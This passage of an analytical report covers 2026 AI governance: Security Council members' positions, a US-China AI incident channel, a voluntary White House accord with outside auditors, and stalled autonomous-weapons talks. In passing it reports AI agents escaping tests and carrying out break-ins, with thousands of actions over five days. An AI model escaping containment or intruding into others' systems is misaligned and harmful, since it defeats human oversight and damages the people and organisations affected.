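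### What the five permanent members said

France's position was closest to Guterres's. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said developers must not improve AI faster than people learn to understand, assess and control its risks, which is a good definition of responsible pacing. He asked states to write common rules within the UN and to create a global governance system. He compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the sort of imagery Delangue had objected to.

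British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband accepted the companies' warning more explicitly than the speaker for any other permanent member of the Security Council. He said the companies were telling governments that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster", and he said they were right. He promised to make the control of AI central to the G20 when Britain leads it in 2027, and to seek a single set of global standards.

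Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for the United States. He said worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause" work on it, and he opposed any new global structure for governing it. Instead, he offered allies and partners a share in the benefits. His wording was milder than Trump's, since it was compatible with taking those worries seriously, but the policy was the same.

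Fu Cong asked countries to give equal weight to development and security. He warned of major powers seeking "digital hegemony" and of cliques that force other countries to choose sides in technology. He said AI should be a shared asset for all humanity, and China also wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation. That position resembles Guterres's call for accountability, but Fu's main concern was access. His preferred remedy, open-source AI, would make oversight harder in one respect, because no regulator can withdraw a model once a company has published it for anyone to download. At home, China has rules on algorithms and training data and requires labels on AI-generated content. The labels help people recognise fake pictures, but they don't help contain an agent that has escaped from a test.

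Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must keep control over AI. But he said that each state should set its own controls, and that international dialogue must be intergovernmental and proceed by consensus. Consensus would let any participant block a decision. An intergovernmental forum would give companies and scientists no formal place, whereas Guterres had said a serious summit must include them.

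Four of the five permanent members spoke in favour of controlling AI in some form, and the fifth, the United States, promised to watch it. They disagreed about whether anyone outside their own borders should have a say. A binding resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto, and Kratsios had effectively announced that the United States would vote against any new structure. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, argued that the Council should not wait for a collapse before organising a common defence, but also warned against regulating too much.

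### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The most useful agreement came from a separate three-day summit between Trump and Xi in Washington that week. Both governments then announced a communication channel for AI incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November and agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it threatened humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

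Governments could agree on this even if they disagreed about the risk of extinction. A government that fears only cyberattacks still wants to know whether an intrusion into its power grid is an attack by a rival or an accident at one of the rival's companies. If it mistakes an accident for an attack, it may retaliate.

Guterres had asked the leading countries to share information on safety risks, and the channel partly does that for two of them. But he deserves little credit for it, because the two governments were already discussing the idea before he spoke. The channel is also narrower than his request, which was for warnings about emerging risks that a government could use before anything went wrong. An incident channel is most useful afterwards. The November dialogue was the better place for such warnings, since the two sides planned to discuss risks and benefits more generally there.

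Speed is another limit. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days, Stanciuc reports. That works out as

17,600 ÷ 5 = 3,520 actions a day, or one roughly every 25 seconds

If officials took a day to confirm an incident and telephone their counterparts, agents working at that pace would take about 3,500 further actions in the meantime. The Cold War hotline worked because leaders had hours to make decisions before a crisis became a war. With AI, the victim has to rely mostly on its own defences, and the channel can mainly keep the two governments from misreading what happened.

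The White House also announced that Trump and Xi would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Researchers use "super intelligence" for the kind of system that worries Hinton and Bengio, so officials who use it for all AI, including email filters, will need another term for that kind of system.

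### The White House accord

On 29 September, a week after Guterres's speech, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The White House announced deadlines for these commitments on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

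The accord went further than Trump's speech had suggested, and further than a promise to monitor AI. Guterres had said that the danger lay in "capability without oversight", and the accord's outside auditor is a form of oversight. But he had asked for credible, independent oversight, and there are several reasons to doubt that the accord provides it.

The companies are to hire their own auditors. Public companies also choose and pay the accountants who check their books, and this works tolerably well, mainly because the law sets accounting rules and a regulator can punish accountants who approve false accounts. Without similar rules and a regulator, an AI auditor has a strong incentive to please the client.

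The auditors are also due to be in place a month before the minimum standards, so at first they will have no common standard to audit against. They could use the month to learn how each company works. But if the standards are late or vague, each company and its auditor will have to decide what counts as adequate.

Even a good audit of internal controls has limits. If a company requires two engineers to approve any test in which an agent can reach the internet, an auditor can confirm from the records that two engineers approved each one, but not that they understood what the agent might do. The audit would probably catch carelessness, which seems to have contributed to the incidents of summer 2026, but it would not supply the missing method for controlling highly capable AI.

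The accord is voluntary, so it gives nobody the right to stop a company, and all six companies in it are American. Guterres warned in September that voluntary pauses would fail if they were isolated and unverifiable. The accord is not a pause, but part of his objection applies to it because a Chinese developer has no reason to match standards that it never accepted and cannot see enforced. The auditors might eventually make enforcement easier to see by publishing what they find.

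The companies' own warnings and the summer's break-ins are more likely than Guterres's speech to have led to the accord, which did not come from the UN. The accord's timing is not evidence that the speech caused it, because Trump had already said on 13 September, nine days before Guterres spoke, that the government could introduce safeguards.

### The missed deadline on killer robots

Autonomous weapons were the only subject on which Guterres had set governments a firm deadline. In 2023 he asked them to conclude a treaty by 2026. Xinhua reported that on 24 November he was still urging the Security Council to launch the negotiations. This suggests that the review conference in Geneva, which he had addressed on 16 November, had not agreed to start them. Only five weeks of the year remained, which was too little time to negotiate a treaty.

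The consensus rule in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons explains much of the delay, but governments that want a treaty have other options. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. The treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote a few days later. In 1997 a group of governments banned anti-personnel landmines in talks outside the UN.

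Either route could produce a treaty on autonomous weapons without the countries most likely to build them. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban. Most of the world did, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, probably sooner, since an army that waits for a human decision may lose to one that doesn't. Zelenskyy, whose country is at war, worried about machines making the decisions and asked for peace before that happened, perhaps because he did not expect either side to hold back while the fighting continued.

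### The framework and the next Secretary-General

There was still no multilateral framework for AI risk in late November, when Guterres told the Security Council that governments should be "working toward" one. His requests had hardly changed in two months, but he gave the Council different reasons for them. He described an uncontrolled race, driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry, and said the demand for energy, water and minerals was already inflaming tensions between countries. He also said AI-driven falsehoods made peace harder to reach, because parties must agree on what is real before they can agree on peace. The Council routinely deals with such dangers, and a government can accept that they are real without believing that AI might end humanity.

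Britain's plan for the G20 is the most promising route to common standards. The group includes both the United States and China, and it is small enough for its members to negotiate seriously. But its leaders work by consensus, so Trump could block the plan there as easily as at the UN, and their declarations are not binding. Most of the UN's 193 members have no seat in the group, and Guterres complained in November that most states had had little say in the technologies that would shape their futures. Those states will have a seat at the second session of the Global Dialogue in May 2027, which can discuss standards but not impose them.

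The race to succeed Guterres was still open on the day of his speech, ABC News reported. The selection method gave all eight candidates a reason to be careful about AI, because each needed to avoid both an American and a Chinese veto. The American president had called the fear of AI a hoax, while China wanted more shared governance. A candidate could safely praise the benefits of AI and promise to share them more widely. Repeating Guterres's warnings would have been riskier for a candidate than for Guterres, who had no third term to seek.

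The candidates' careers may therefore be a better guide than their campaign speeches. Argentina put forward Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who knows better than almost anyone what inspectors can do in a country that does not want them. Costa Rica put forward Rebeca Grynspan, the head of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* focused on the gap between the few countries that lead in AI and the many that have little of it. Her background suggests she would pay more attention to the third of Guterres's threats than to the first, although another incident like the one at Hugging Face might change those priorities for whoever took office in January 2027.
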